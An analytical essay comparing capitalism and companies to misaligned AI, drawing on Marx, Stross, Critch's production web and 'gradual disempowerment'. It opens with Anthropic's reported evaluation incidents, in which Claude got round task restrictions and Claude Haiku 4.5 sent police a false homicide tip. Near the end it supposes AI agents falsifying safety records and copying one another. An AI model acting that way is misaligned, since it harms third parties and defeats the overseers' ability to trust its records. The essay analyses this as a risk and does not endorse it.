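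Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence". When Claude could not finish a task as set, it went around the restriction instead of stopping. *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum, notes that the cases Anthropic describes in detail arose during ordinary jobs such as searching the web, filling in forms and collecting data, and that nobody had asked Claude to attack anything.

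The best-known case fits the pattern less well. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia's police a made-up tip about an unsolved homicide while inventing and performing example tasks on random webpages. Anthropic had told it not to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions", as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes. Sending the tip was plainly bad, but Claude's instructions had failed to forbid it, so the workarounds are better examples of a system departing from actual restrictions.

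Training is a more likely explanation than competition for why a model would treat a fee as an obstacle to get around. If developers reward a model for finishing tasks and rarely penalise it for how it does so, it can learn to get past whatever is in the way. A public laboratory with no rivals and nothing to sell could train a model like that by accident. Competition might explain why a company rushes training or testing, but Anthropic gained nothing from free access to a state database, and no rival forced Claude to take it.

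Anthropic did not lose control of these models. It switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour, and it judged the real-world impact minimal. Unlike the potters, who said they could not afford to stop what they were doing, Anthropic was able to stop. The weak point was noticing the behaviour, since a company can't correct an action it doesn't know about. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police about the false tip on 7 October, 81 days after Claude had sent it. The police had already marked it as spam.

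The cases also don't show how common the behaviour is. As Rijo notes, Anthropic did not give the number of incidents or the share of runs in which they occurred. It suggested that clearer instructions might have prevented some of them, but admitted that people give its models vague tasks every day.

### Companies as "slow AI"

People were comparing capitalism with AI well before companies had AI agents that could misbehave on websites. The science fiction writer Charles Stross described companies as "very old, very slow" AIs in *Dude, you broke the Future!*, a talk he gave at a hackers' congress in Leipzig in December 2017. Ted Chiang shared the view, according to Boing Boing (2017).

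Stross began with the eighteenth-century legal writer Stewart Kyd, who defined a corporation as many individuals united in one body, with an artificial form and the capacity to act in some respects as an individual. Stross asked his audience whether that sounded like a piece of software. He argued that companies have goals and outlast their staff, whom they can replace one at a time, and that even a chief executive must leave if he damages the company.

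Stross then compared companies to the paperclip maximiser, the imaginary AI that turns everything it can reach into paper clips. A company's overt goal might be to make electric cars or sell insurance, but every company also has the implicit goal of bringing in revenue, because one that makes no money goes bust or "a bigger predator" eats it. (Revenue is not profit, and a company can go bankrupt while its sales grow, but the point about survival stands.) Sometimes a company pursues the implicit goal by changing its surroundings rather than its product. The car industry, in Stross's example, lobbied for roads and for laws that suited drivers. He put deaths from road accidents, a side effect of selling cars, at about one and a quarter million a year.

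Stross used the comparison to tease Elon Musk, who feared paperclip maximisers while running several companies, but it doesn't show that Musk had nothing to fear. Stross said that regulation is our main way to control companies, and that it often fails because regulators come from the industry or act too late. The European rule on website cookies, for example, dates from 2011, when sites already had other ways to track people. He added that regulation works even worse against "true AIs" that change too fast for the law. Although he doubted in 2017 that human-like, self-directed machines would arrive soon, his comparison implies that they would be harder to control than companies.

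Eliezer Yudkowsky made a different objection to the comparison in *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital. He granted that a company beats any individual at work that many people can share. Boeing, for example, designs better airliners than any one of its engineers could. But a company the size of Microsoft that wanted to win at Go in 2010 would have had to find its best player, and would have played about as well as that person. In 1999 Garry Kasparov beat a huge crowd of chess players who voted on their moves over the internet.

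Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, explained this limit with a simple model of a company that always picks the best idea its staff come up with. As an invented example, suppose the quality of one person's ideas averages 100, with a standard deviation of 10. The best idea would then average about 115 with ten people, 125 with a hundred and 132 with a thousand. Each tenfold increase in staff improves the best idea by less than the one before. The model probably still overstates what a company can do, because it assumes that managers can recognise the best idea. A company of Go players would probably have rejected AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a mistake to expert commentators but turned out to be excellent.

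Miles also pointed out that adding staff lets a company do more work in a week, but doesn't let it react faster than people can approve the reaction. This limit is one reason governments can keep up with companies at all.

Yudkowsky's other main argument is that the people inside a company want things besides its profit, and courts can punish them individually. If a manager had a rival's chief executive murdered, the company might gain, but the manager would risk prison. Tobacco companies have behaved terribly, but their employees would presumably refuse to help turn everyone into paper clips. A hypothetical superintelligent AI would have no such employees. It could also improve how it thinks and run many copies of itself that cooperate perfectly, neither of which a company can do with its staff.

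These replies are right about companies made only of people. Miles deliberately left out companies that use AI because they make the comparison circular. That was reasonable when he made the video, but companies now give AI agents work that used to need a team, so the limits on companies' speed and intelligence have begun to loosen. The limit on their motives also loosens wherever an agent replaces an employee who might have balked.

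### A model of capital in the language of AI

Stross compared AI with individual companies. In *Capital as Artificial Intelligence*, Carissimo and Korecki (2024) tried to describe capital as a whole using the mathematics of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by taking actions and receiving numerical rewards. They define capital as "a historical agential system" within society, made up of quantified value and whatever acts to maximise that value.

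The model's two main parts are an agent and an environment. The agent, written λ, uses the history of observations and actions so far to assign a probability to each possible next action. The environment, e, responds with probabilities for what the agent will observe next. Capital comes in small units, such as pounds or pence, and each unit gives its agent something to observe and something to do. Actions can create new units, which are then included in the next round.

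The cotton merchant fits this easily. His £100 lets him observe the price of cotton and buy 2,000 lbs of it. When he sells for £110, his reward is 10 new units, and he enters the next round with 110. His goal is to make this sum as large as possible:

π = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is his reward now, r₁ is his reward one round later, and γ is a number below 1 that sets how much he cares about the future. If γ is 0.9, he prefers £10 now to £12 in two rounds' time, because £12 × 0.9² is only £9.72. If γ is 0.95, the same £12 is worth £10.83 to him, so he waits.

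Carissimo and Korecki conclude that AI systems can be agents of capital. A social media platform's recommendation program, for example, takes in data about users and produces attention that the platform can sell. They also conclude that capital itself can be "artificially intelligent", to the extent that calculation rather than human judgement decides what happens to each unit of capital. In this sense, capital would become more like an AI if a trading program replaced a fund manager who refuses to buy tobacco shares on moral grounds.

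The first conclusion is useful because it describes AI as a new kind of carrier for an old process. The second depends on the false claim that every numerical procedure is a form of optimisation. A shopkeeper who adds 50 per cent to the cost of everything she sells is following a numerical rule without searching for the best price. Carissimo and Korecki also give no way to measure how far calculation has taken over, and they leave testing the model against real crises to future work.

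For a comparison with Marx, the model has a more serious gap. Carissimo and Korecki stipulate that a capital agent's goal is to accumulate, which is what Marx tried to explain. The merchant who spends his profit on dinners falls outside the definition, and nothing in the model forces him to go back to accumulating. The model contains no workers, courts or competition, and nobody in it can lose money. Each reward is a whole number of units and never negative, so the merchant can earn £10 or nothing but can't lose £10. Without losses there are no bankruptcies, and the threat of bankruptcy forced the potters to grow their capital.

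### Do markets already do what people want?

Many economists would say all these comparisons start from a mistake. Stross treats profit as something like a foreign goal that companies pursue at people's expense, but in a competitive market a company usually makes a profit by selling people things they want.

Hayek's classic argument, in the same 1945 article as his example of tin, is that prices let people act on millions of facts that no planner could collect, such as which ships are about to sail half empty. If a manufacturer spends £9 on cloth, labour and rent and sells the shirt for £10, its buyer was willing to pay more for it than the materials and labour would have fetched elsewhere. If it sells for £8, he has used up things that other people had better uses for, and his loss gives him a reason to stop. On this view ΔM, the increase that looks pointless in Marx's formula, is a rough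 sign that somebody's wants are being met.

Hayek agreed with Marx that nobody directs the market, but considered this its great advantage. So even a committed defender of capitalism can accept that capital is a human product its makers don't control, and Hayek's argument doesn't support the demystifying objection. It does challenge the use of capital as a warning, because a process can be out of anyone's control and still serve people well.

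The first of two standard answers is that prices leave out *externalities*, costs that fall on people who are neither buyer nor seller. Stross mentions leaded petrol, which companies began selling in the 1920s because the lead stopped engines from knocking. Suppose the lead saved drivers 2p a litre compared with another additive but did 5p worth of harm to children living near busy roads. Drivers would keep buying it, and society as a whole would lose 3p on every litre, even though prices accurately reflected what buyers wanted. Governments eventually banned it, but Algeria, the last country to stop selling it for cars, did so only in 2021.

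The second answer is that markets weigh people's wants by how much money they can spend on them. Suppose a drug company can develop either a cure for a disease that affects 10,000 poor patients, who can each pay £5, or a baldness treatment that 1,000 rich customers would each buy for £200. If both cost the same to develop, the company will choose the baldness treatment because it would bring in £200,000 rather than £50,000. The price system works exactly as Hayek described, and the patients' wants hardly affect the decision because they have so little money to spend.

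Carissimo and Korecki add the less familiar objection that prices also shape the wants they are supposed to reflect. In a housing bubble, for instance, people want houses partly because prices are rising, so we can learn little from the price about what they would have wanted otherwise.

Most economists accept the two standard answers in principle but disagree about how often they matter. Taxes, bans and benefits can deal with many of the cases. Even so, Hayek's defenders have a good point that markets work as well as they do because manufacturers look after customers who could take their money elsewhere. That discipline carries over to AI only in part. A company that sells an AI system will lose customers if it serves them badly, but the people it harms may not be customers. The Philadelphia police had never bought anything from the model that sent them the false tip, so they had no business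 to take elsewhere.

### What centuries of survival show

If capital is already a kind of misaligned superintelligence, people have lived with one for about 250 years, counting from the first cotton mills, and most of them have become much richer. Some people conclude that a misaligned AI would be nothing to worry about. Arbital calls this sort of reasoning "precedented therefore harmless".

Survival is some evidence of safety, but it can't rule out a small risk. In the table below, a catastrophe means an event that ends civilisation, and its chance is the same every year.

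| Yearly chance of catastrophe | Chance of surviving 250 years | Chance of catastrophe in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 98% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 78% | 10% |
| 1% | 8% | 63% |
| 2% | 0.6% | 87% |

If the yearly risk of catastrophe had been 2 per cent, surviving for 250 years would have been very surprising, so we can be fairly confident that the risk was lower. But survival would not be very surprising at a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent, which would still add up to a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe over the next century. Some philosophers would discount the evidence further, because anyone able to look back on the record must belong to a civilisation that survived.

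The table is also based on a constant risk, which is doubtful. Businesses in 1800 could ruin a river or a town, but they could not have changed the climate. The record is also partly due to people who corrected the market's course. For example, nearly every government agreed to phase out the refrigerants that were destroying the ozone layer, and nobody knows how the past 50 years would have gone if they had not.

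Avoiding extinction is a low standard. In the same 250 years, plantation owners sold the mills cotton grown by slaves. A person can reasonably want to avoid losing control of AI even if she is sure somebody would survive it.

The record's main weakness as evidence about AI is that it comes entirely from a process that needed people. Some of those people refused to do particular things, and almost none of them wanted to die. The methods that kept companies in check relied on this. Fines deter a company because its shareholders want to keep their money, and the threat of prison deters a manager because he wants to stay free. These methods are still worth using because they apply to the people who build and run AI systems, but they would not deter a system that had already escaped those people's control.

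## Whether capital could go on growing without people

Strikes, fines and prison sentences restrain companies through the people who work for or own them. If AI systems took over what those people do, most of these restraints on capital might disappear. Capital might instead stop growing, because in Marx's theory profit comes only from human labour-power. Marx sketched a similar argument in his notebooks, although he drew a hopeful conclusion from it.

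### Attendants to a machine

The argument comes from a passage Marx wrote in early 1858, in the manuscript that editors later published as the *Grundrisse*. People usually call the passage the "Fragment on Machines". *Marx against Marx* traces that title to Renato Solmi, who translated the passage into Italian in 1964. It criticizes the title for missing the point, since Marx was interested in a connected system of machinery, not separate machines.

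Workers using hand tools direct the work with their own skill. In the system Marx describes, the machine "possesses skill and strength in place of the worker", who feeds it, watches it and guards against interruptions. Marx copied out Andrew Ure's description of the factory as a "vast automaton" and wrote that workers become its "conscious linkages". The science that makes the machine run acts on them as an alien power because they don't have it themselves. According to *On the origins of Marx's general intellect*, Marx had met this idea in the work of the utopian socialist William Thompson, who argued that knowledge can work against workers once machines have separated it from them.

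Marx thought this development would undermine capital because production needs less and less labour time, but capital still measures wealth by it. Postone later took up this argument. Marx wrote that capital therefore "works towards its own dissolution as the form dominating production". He argued that once direct labour is no longer the great source of wealth, labour time can't remain the measure of wealth, and production based on exchange value breaks down. He expected workers to take over the surplus they had been producing for others, and everyone to have more free time.

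Marx was describing an economy that still needed people. He calls direct labour a subordinate but "indispensable" part of production, and someone still supervises the machines. He also separates machines from capital. A loom could go on weaving after it had stopped being anyone's capital, so he expected production to continue after one way of organising it had ended. He doesn't explain why workers would be strong enough to take over the machines when the machines needed so few of them.

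### Counting in labour

*Sraffa on von Bortkiewicz* (Gehrke and Kurz, 2006) gives Marx's formula for the rate of profit as S/(C + V), where S is surplus-value, C is constant capital (equipment and materials) and V is variable capital (wages). Suppose employers lay out 100 in total, and workers spend half their time producing the equivalent of their wages.

| | Equipment and materials (C) | Wages (V) | Value workers add | Surplus-value (S) | Rate of profit |
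|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 80 | 20 | 40 | 20 | 20% |
| Nearly complete automation | 98 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2% |
| Complete automation | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Employers couldn't make up the loss by pushing the remaining workers harder. With automation nearly complete, those workers add 4 in value, so the surplus couldn't exceed 4 even if they needed no wages. Marx made this point in the third volume of *Capital* with the example of two workers who could live on air.

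A single firm can still automate and prosper. Suppose two firms each invest 100. One has replaced all its workers, while the other's workers produce a surplus of 40. If competition evens out their returns, each firm gets 20. According to Morris-Suzuki's *Robots and Capitalism* (1984), the Belgian Marxist Ernest Mandel thought automated firms could profit only by absorbing surplus-value from elsewhere in this way. In *Marx after Marxism*, Nesbitt (2017) likewise expects automation to destroy the source of profit for the system as a whole, not for any one capital.

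Morris-Suzuki cited an estimate that the number of robots in the world had grown from under 1,000 in 1970 to over 30,000 in 1982. She argued that factories might run without workers and still produce a surplus, as long as people kept designing new programs for them. She expected programming to be automated as well, so this source of surplus would only be temporary.

If Marx is right that only human labor creates surplus value, capital could not continue as an "automatic subject" without workers. The circuit M–C–M′ would end with no more money than it began with, so an owner would have no reason to repeat it.

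### Counting in machines

Now suppose that 100 machines can make 110 machines in a year without human help, and wear out in the process. Their owner ends the year with 10 more machines than he started with, a profit of 10 per cent. If he reinvests everything, he will have 259 machines after ten years.

On Marx's accounting, all 259 machines have no value. A thing's value depends on the labour that people now need to make it, and making 110 of these machines takes 100 machines and no labour. If each machine has value *v*, then 110*v* = 100*v*, so *v* must be zero. The number of machines can grow while their total value stays at zero, because value measures hours of human work.

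Economists usually credit this thought experiment to Vladimir Dmitriev, a Russian who imagined in 1898 that machines made everything and found that profit could still exist. He deserves the credit for the idea, but less for the arithmetic. Gehrke and Kurz point out that his analysis assumed production runs in one direction through a finite number of steps, whereas production is circular when machines make machines. The mathematician John von Neumann analysed circular production in a 1937 paper, in which the rate of interest equals the economy's fastest steady rate of growth, just as the owner's profit and his stock of machines both grow at 10 per cent. *Humans robots values* (Cockshott and Renaud, 2016) uses von Neumann's economics to examine how robots would affect profit.

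Steedman, the critic of labour values, answered Morris-Suzuki in 1985 in an article also called *Robots and Capitalism*. His example has three industries.

| Industry | Software used up | Hardware used up | Labour | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 1 | 1 | 1, then 0 | 5 software |
| Hardware | 3 | 5 | 0 | 8 hardware |
| Consumer good | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 consumer good |

Together they use up and replace 5 units of software and 8 of hardware, which leaves one unit of the consumer good. Steedman then finds the prices at which every industry earns the same rate of profit.

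While people still write the software and receive half a unit of the consumer good as wages, the software and hardware used are worth about 3.75 units of that good. The owners keep the other half unit, a profit rate of 13.3 per cent. Once machines write the software too, the inputs are worth about 3.15 units and the owners keep the whole unit, a profit rate of 31.7 per cent. Surplus-value falls from 0.5 to zero, while the rate of profit more than doubles. Steedman concluded that full automation exposes a limit of the labour theory of value, not of capitalism.

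Defenders of Marx can question what the numbers mean. In a 1998 online discussion, Arthur accepted them but said that the owners were getting "quasi rents" (income from temporarily scarce equipment) rather than profit. In a similar exchange, Bhandari (1999) described the owners' return as a share of output that they claim by right of ownership and that does not come from surplus labour. Cosmonaut's *The Relevance of Marx's Value Theory in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) similarly complains that people who believe in a fully automated capitalism equate the growth of productive forces with the accumulation of capital.

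In Marx's theory, capital is a relation between people, so Marxists can consistently say that an economy of self-reproducing machines would no longer be capitalist. But the name makes little difference to people outside that economy. If the machines' owner needs a town's water to cool them, it doesn't help the townspeople that the machines no longer produce value in Marx's sense.

An automatic subject without workers therefore seems possible in the sense that matters for control. Something would have to replace labour as the quantity that persists and grows, perhaps money or an input that everything else depends on. Zachariah (2007) suggested that if one scarce input limited all production in an automated economy, prices would follow the amount of that input in each product, much as Marx thought they followed the amount of labour.

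### Who would buy the machines?

Another reason to think that capital needs people is that they buy what it produces. Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky, a contemporary of Dmitriev, thought capital could do without most of these customers. He argued that production creates its own market, because makers of machines buy machines from one another. As technology advanced, he wrote, the economy would come to resemble "a mechanism existing on its own", with human consumption playing only a minor part. Howard and King note in *Russian Revisionism and Marxian Economy* that this implied profit could not come from exploited labour alone, but that Tugan-Baranovsky "made nothing of this".

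Luxemburg replied in *The Accumulation of Capital* that he had proved only that the sums could continue until the ink and paper ran out. She also quoted the German Marxist Karl Kautsky, who pointed out that hundreds of firms may help to make one shirt by supplying cotton, rails and steam engines. From inside an industrial country it can look as if rails and engines are made for their own sake, but they eventually help to produce things people use, such as the shirt.

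This was a good reply about the economy of their time, in which owners wanted to live well and lenders wanted to see sales. It is less convincing about firms in which software makes the decisions. A program whose goal is to enlarge a company's assets has no use for consumer goods such as shirts, and its purchases of machines would be another such program's sales. Luxemburg's complaint still applies in one respect, because a diagram can show only that such an economy is consistent, and engineers would have to show that it is possible.

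### Four people who can stop the mill

Workers' bargaining power depends on whether an employer can do without them, which has little to do with who creates value. So the labour theory doesn't guarantee them that power, even though it seems to imply that capital will always need them.

Suppose a mill replaces 96 of its 100 workers with machines, and the last four keep the power supply running. If nobody else can do their job, they can stop the whole mill and may win better terms than the original 100 did. If the owner can train substitutes in a week, the four have almost no bargaining power. By Marx's accounting, they contribute very little surplus-value in either case.

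A few workers may therefore gain leverage before all workers lose it. Once machines can look after the power supply too, the four will no longer be able to shut everything down, or even stop part of it. High wages for the remaining specialists would be poor evidence that people in general were keeping control.

### Capital without humanity

In *Inhuman Power* (2019), Nick Dyer-Witheford, Atle Mikkola Kjøsen and James Steinhoff take seriously the possibility that capitalism could do without human beings. They expect AI to become a general condition of production, like electricity and roads. They also ask whether a machine that could do everything a human worker can would create value, and they find nothing in the concept of labour-power that limits it to humans. If such machines did create value, the surplus in the fully automated economy needn't be zero, because the machines would be a new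 working class.

The ability to work isn't enough to create value in Marx's sense, though. Cosmonaut's *Why Machines Don't Create Value* (2021) sets out the familiar objection that a horse pulling a cart works as hard as the person who loads it. Marx's answer has to rest on social position as well as effort. A worker owns her capacity to work and has to sell it to live, while a company that runs an AI model owns or rents the model and pays for its electricity, as a carter pays for hay. To create value, an AI system would probably need something like a worker's legal standing, which no country has given to an AI system.

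Capital could lose its human owners more easily. Companies already own shares in other companies. The law professor Shawn Bayern argued in 2014 that American company law might let someone found a company, bind it to follow a program's decisions, and then resign as its last member. Judges and registry clerks would have to accept this arrangement, so people could still undo it.

The British philosopher Nick Land welcomes the prospect of capital growing without people, which most of these writers fear. While teaching at the University of Warwick in the 1990s, he wrote that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future". He sees capitalism and artificial intelligence as a single process in which intelligence assembles itself out of human materials, and he thinks attempts to restrain it only slow it down. His picture of capital is close to Jappe's, but he does not share Jappe's wish to abolish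 the automatic subject.

Land assumes that capital would keep its direction without people. But rivals, lenders and courts give it that direction, and people still run all three. Something would have to take over those roles, and Land's essays evoke the process much better than they explain how it would work. His approval of the process also needs a separate argument, because a process can be certain to win and still be bad, as a plague would be.

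### The production web

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, described a possible mechanism in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021). In his story, companies adopt AI assistants that recommend more profitable decisions. Companies that act on the advice without waiting for a manager do better than those that wait, so software replaces managers and then other staff. The automated companies trade more and more with one another. Some mine ore, others refine it, and others build the mining robots. Eventually they form what Critch calls a *production web*, which can keep going without human workers or customers.

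People get richer at first. The trading is too fast and complicated for regulators to follow. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, the companies are too well defended and too closely tied to basic needs for anyone to stop them. The companies gradually use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

Critch calls this a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning one that leads to much the same outcome whichever agents take part. The shirt manufacturer was in such a process, since his sister would have faced the same prices.

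In the discussion under Critch's post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected that the story depends on AI systems failing the people they work for. Shareholders need drinking water too, so competent and loyal AI advisers would warn them in time if it were threatened.

A warning might not be enough. Suppose 1,000 people each own one automated company. Each company can earn an extra £1 million by using water in a way that does £2 million of damage, spread evenly over all the owners.

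| | Extra profit for an owner | Her share of the damage | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only her company does it | £1,000,000 | £2,000 | £998,000 gain |
| All 1,000 companies do it | £1,000,000 | £2,000,000 | £1,000,000 loss |
| All except hers do it | £0 | £1,998,000 | £1,998,000 loss |

Whatever the others do, each owner is £998,000 better off if her own company uses the water. A loyal adviser would tell her so, and would also tell her to support a law against using it. Christiano is right that good advice makes such a law more likely, but Critch is also right that advice to individual owners can't replace the law. Their disagreement is therefore largely about whether governments could still make and enforce laws quickly enough, which was also the question for the Staffordshire potters.

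### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend the argument from companies to culture and the state. Their mechanism has roughly these steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people's interests partly because they need people as workers, customers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences.
2. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute in many of these roles.
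3. Companies and governments that use the substitute do better than those that don't, so the rest follow.
4. Institutions that no longer need people have less reason to respond to them, and people lose ways of applying pressure.
5. Losses in one area make others worse. For example, automated companies can spend their wealth on shaping laws and public opinion.
6. People eventually have too little influence left to reverse the process.

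Kulveit and colleagues think the result could be an existential catastrophe, even though no step requires a hostile AI or a sudden leap in AI capabilities.

In Marx's account, workers suffer because capital needs their labour and arranges their lives around getting it. But even a harsh mill owner can't let all his spinners starve, because he needs them to work. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, people are in danger because the economy no longer needs them.

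The fourth step is the least certain. Pensioners do little paid work, yet governments in rich countries look after them rather well because they vote. Countries that live on oil are another test, since their governments depend less on taxing workers. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth tends to go with less democracy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo studied countries over much longer periods and found in 2011 that oil had not generally made them less democratic. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and remained one. These cases suggest that institutions can go on serving people they don't strictly need, at least for decades. But Norway's government still needs Norwegians as police officers and civil servants, while a fully automated state wouldn't need people even for those jobs.

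The steps are also compatible with some people keeping control. If AI systems obey their owners, a few hundred owners might direct the whole economy while everyone else lost influence. That would be terrible, but it would still be human rule by a small class, which is the danger the demystifying critics warn about. Humanity would lose control only if the owners couldn't change course either, because of competition or because they no longer understood what their systems were doing.

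*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents the scenario as a flowchart in which AI spreads, takes over paid work, and leaves people unable to afford what they need to survive. In this model, much of the protection has to come late in the chain, from managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met. A guaranteed income would prevent hunger, but it wouldn't restore people's influence, because they would depend on whoever pays it and have nothing they could withhold to keep the payments coming.

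*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. It points out that such scenarios assume, sometimes without saying so, that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose their influence. This is a large assumption, because people who are losing their wages still have votes and can block roads, and companies may lose customers before they have built a network of automated ones. Unrest or a slump could stop the investment that each new generation of AI requires. Such an interruption might preserve people's influence or only delay its loss, depending on how they used the time.

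### How closed is the loop today?

Part of the machine model is becoming real, because companies already use their AI models to help develop the next ones, which is the work Morris-Suzuki expected people to keep for longest. But most of the other steps still depend on people. People decide what the companies build, investors and customers pay for it, and other companies' workers make the chips and build the power stations. Faster research may even make AI companies more dependent on those workers for a while, since it creates more experiments to run, which require more chips.

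AI agents don't have to run a whole economy to weaken one of the old safeguards. Suppose that 20 agents keep a mill's safety records and that each has a 2 per cent chance of falsifying one unprompted. Suppose also that an agent that sees a false record accepted has a 90 per cent chance of doing the same. (Both figures are invented.)

There is about a 33 per cent chance that at least one of the 20 agents will start falsifying records. If one does, and the other 19 see its false record accepted, about 17 of them will follow. A single agent is therefore a worry for someone who wants honest records, whereas a single employee out of 20 was a worry for the mill owner who wanted to falsify his safety records, because that employee might refuse.

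Testing such agents one at a time would hardly reveal the danger, because each would behave honestly in about 98 tests out of 100.

A self-sustaining economy would have to replace its own chips, robots and power stations without any human labour. In Steedman's example, AI's help with AI research belongs to the industry that uses software and hardware to make more software. His hardware industry uses 3 units of software and 5 of hardware to make 8 of hardware with no labour, and no such industry exists. Until one does, miners, electricians and chip engineers can bring the other two industries to a halt.
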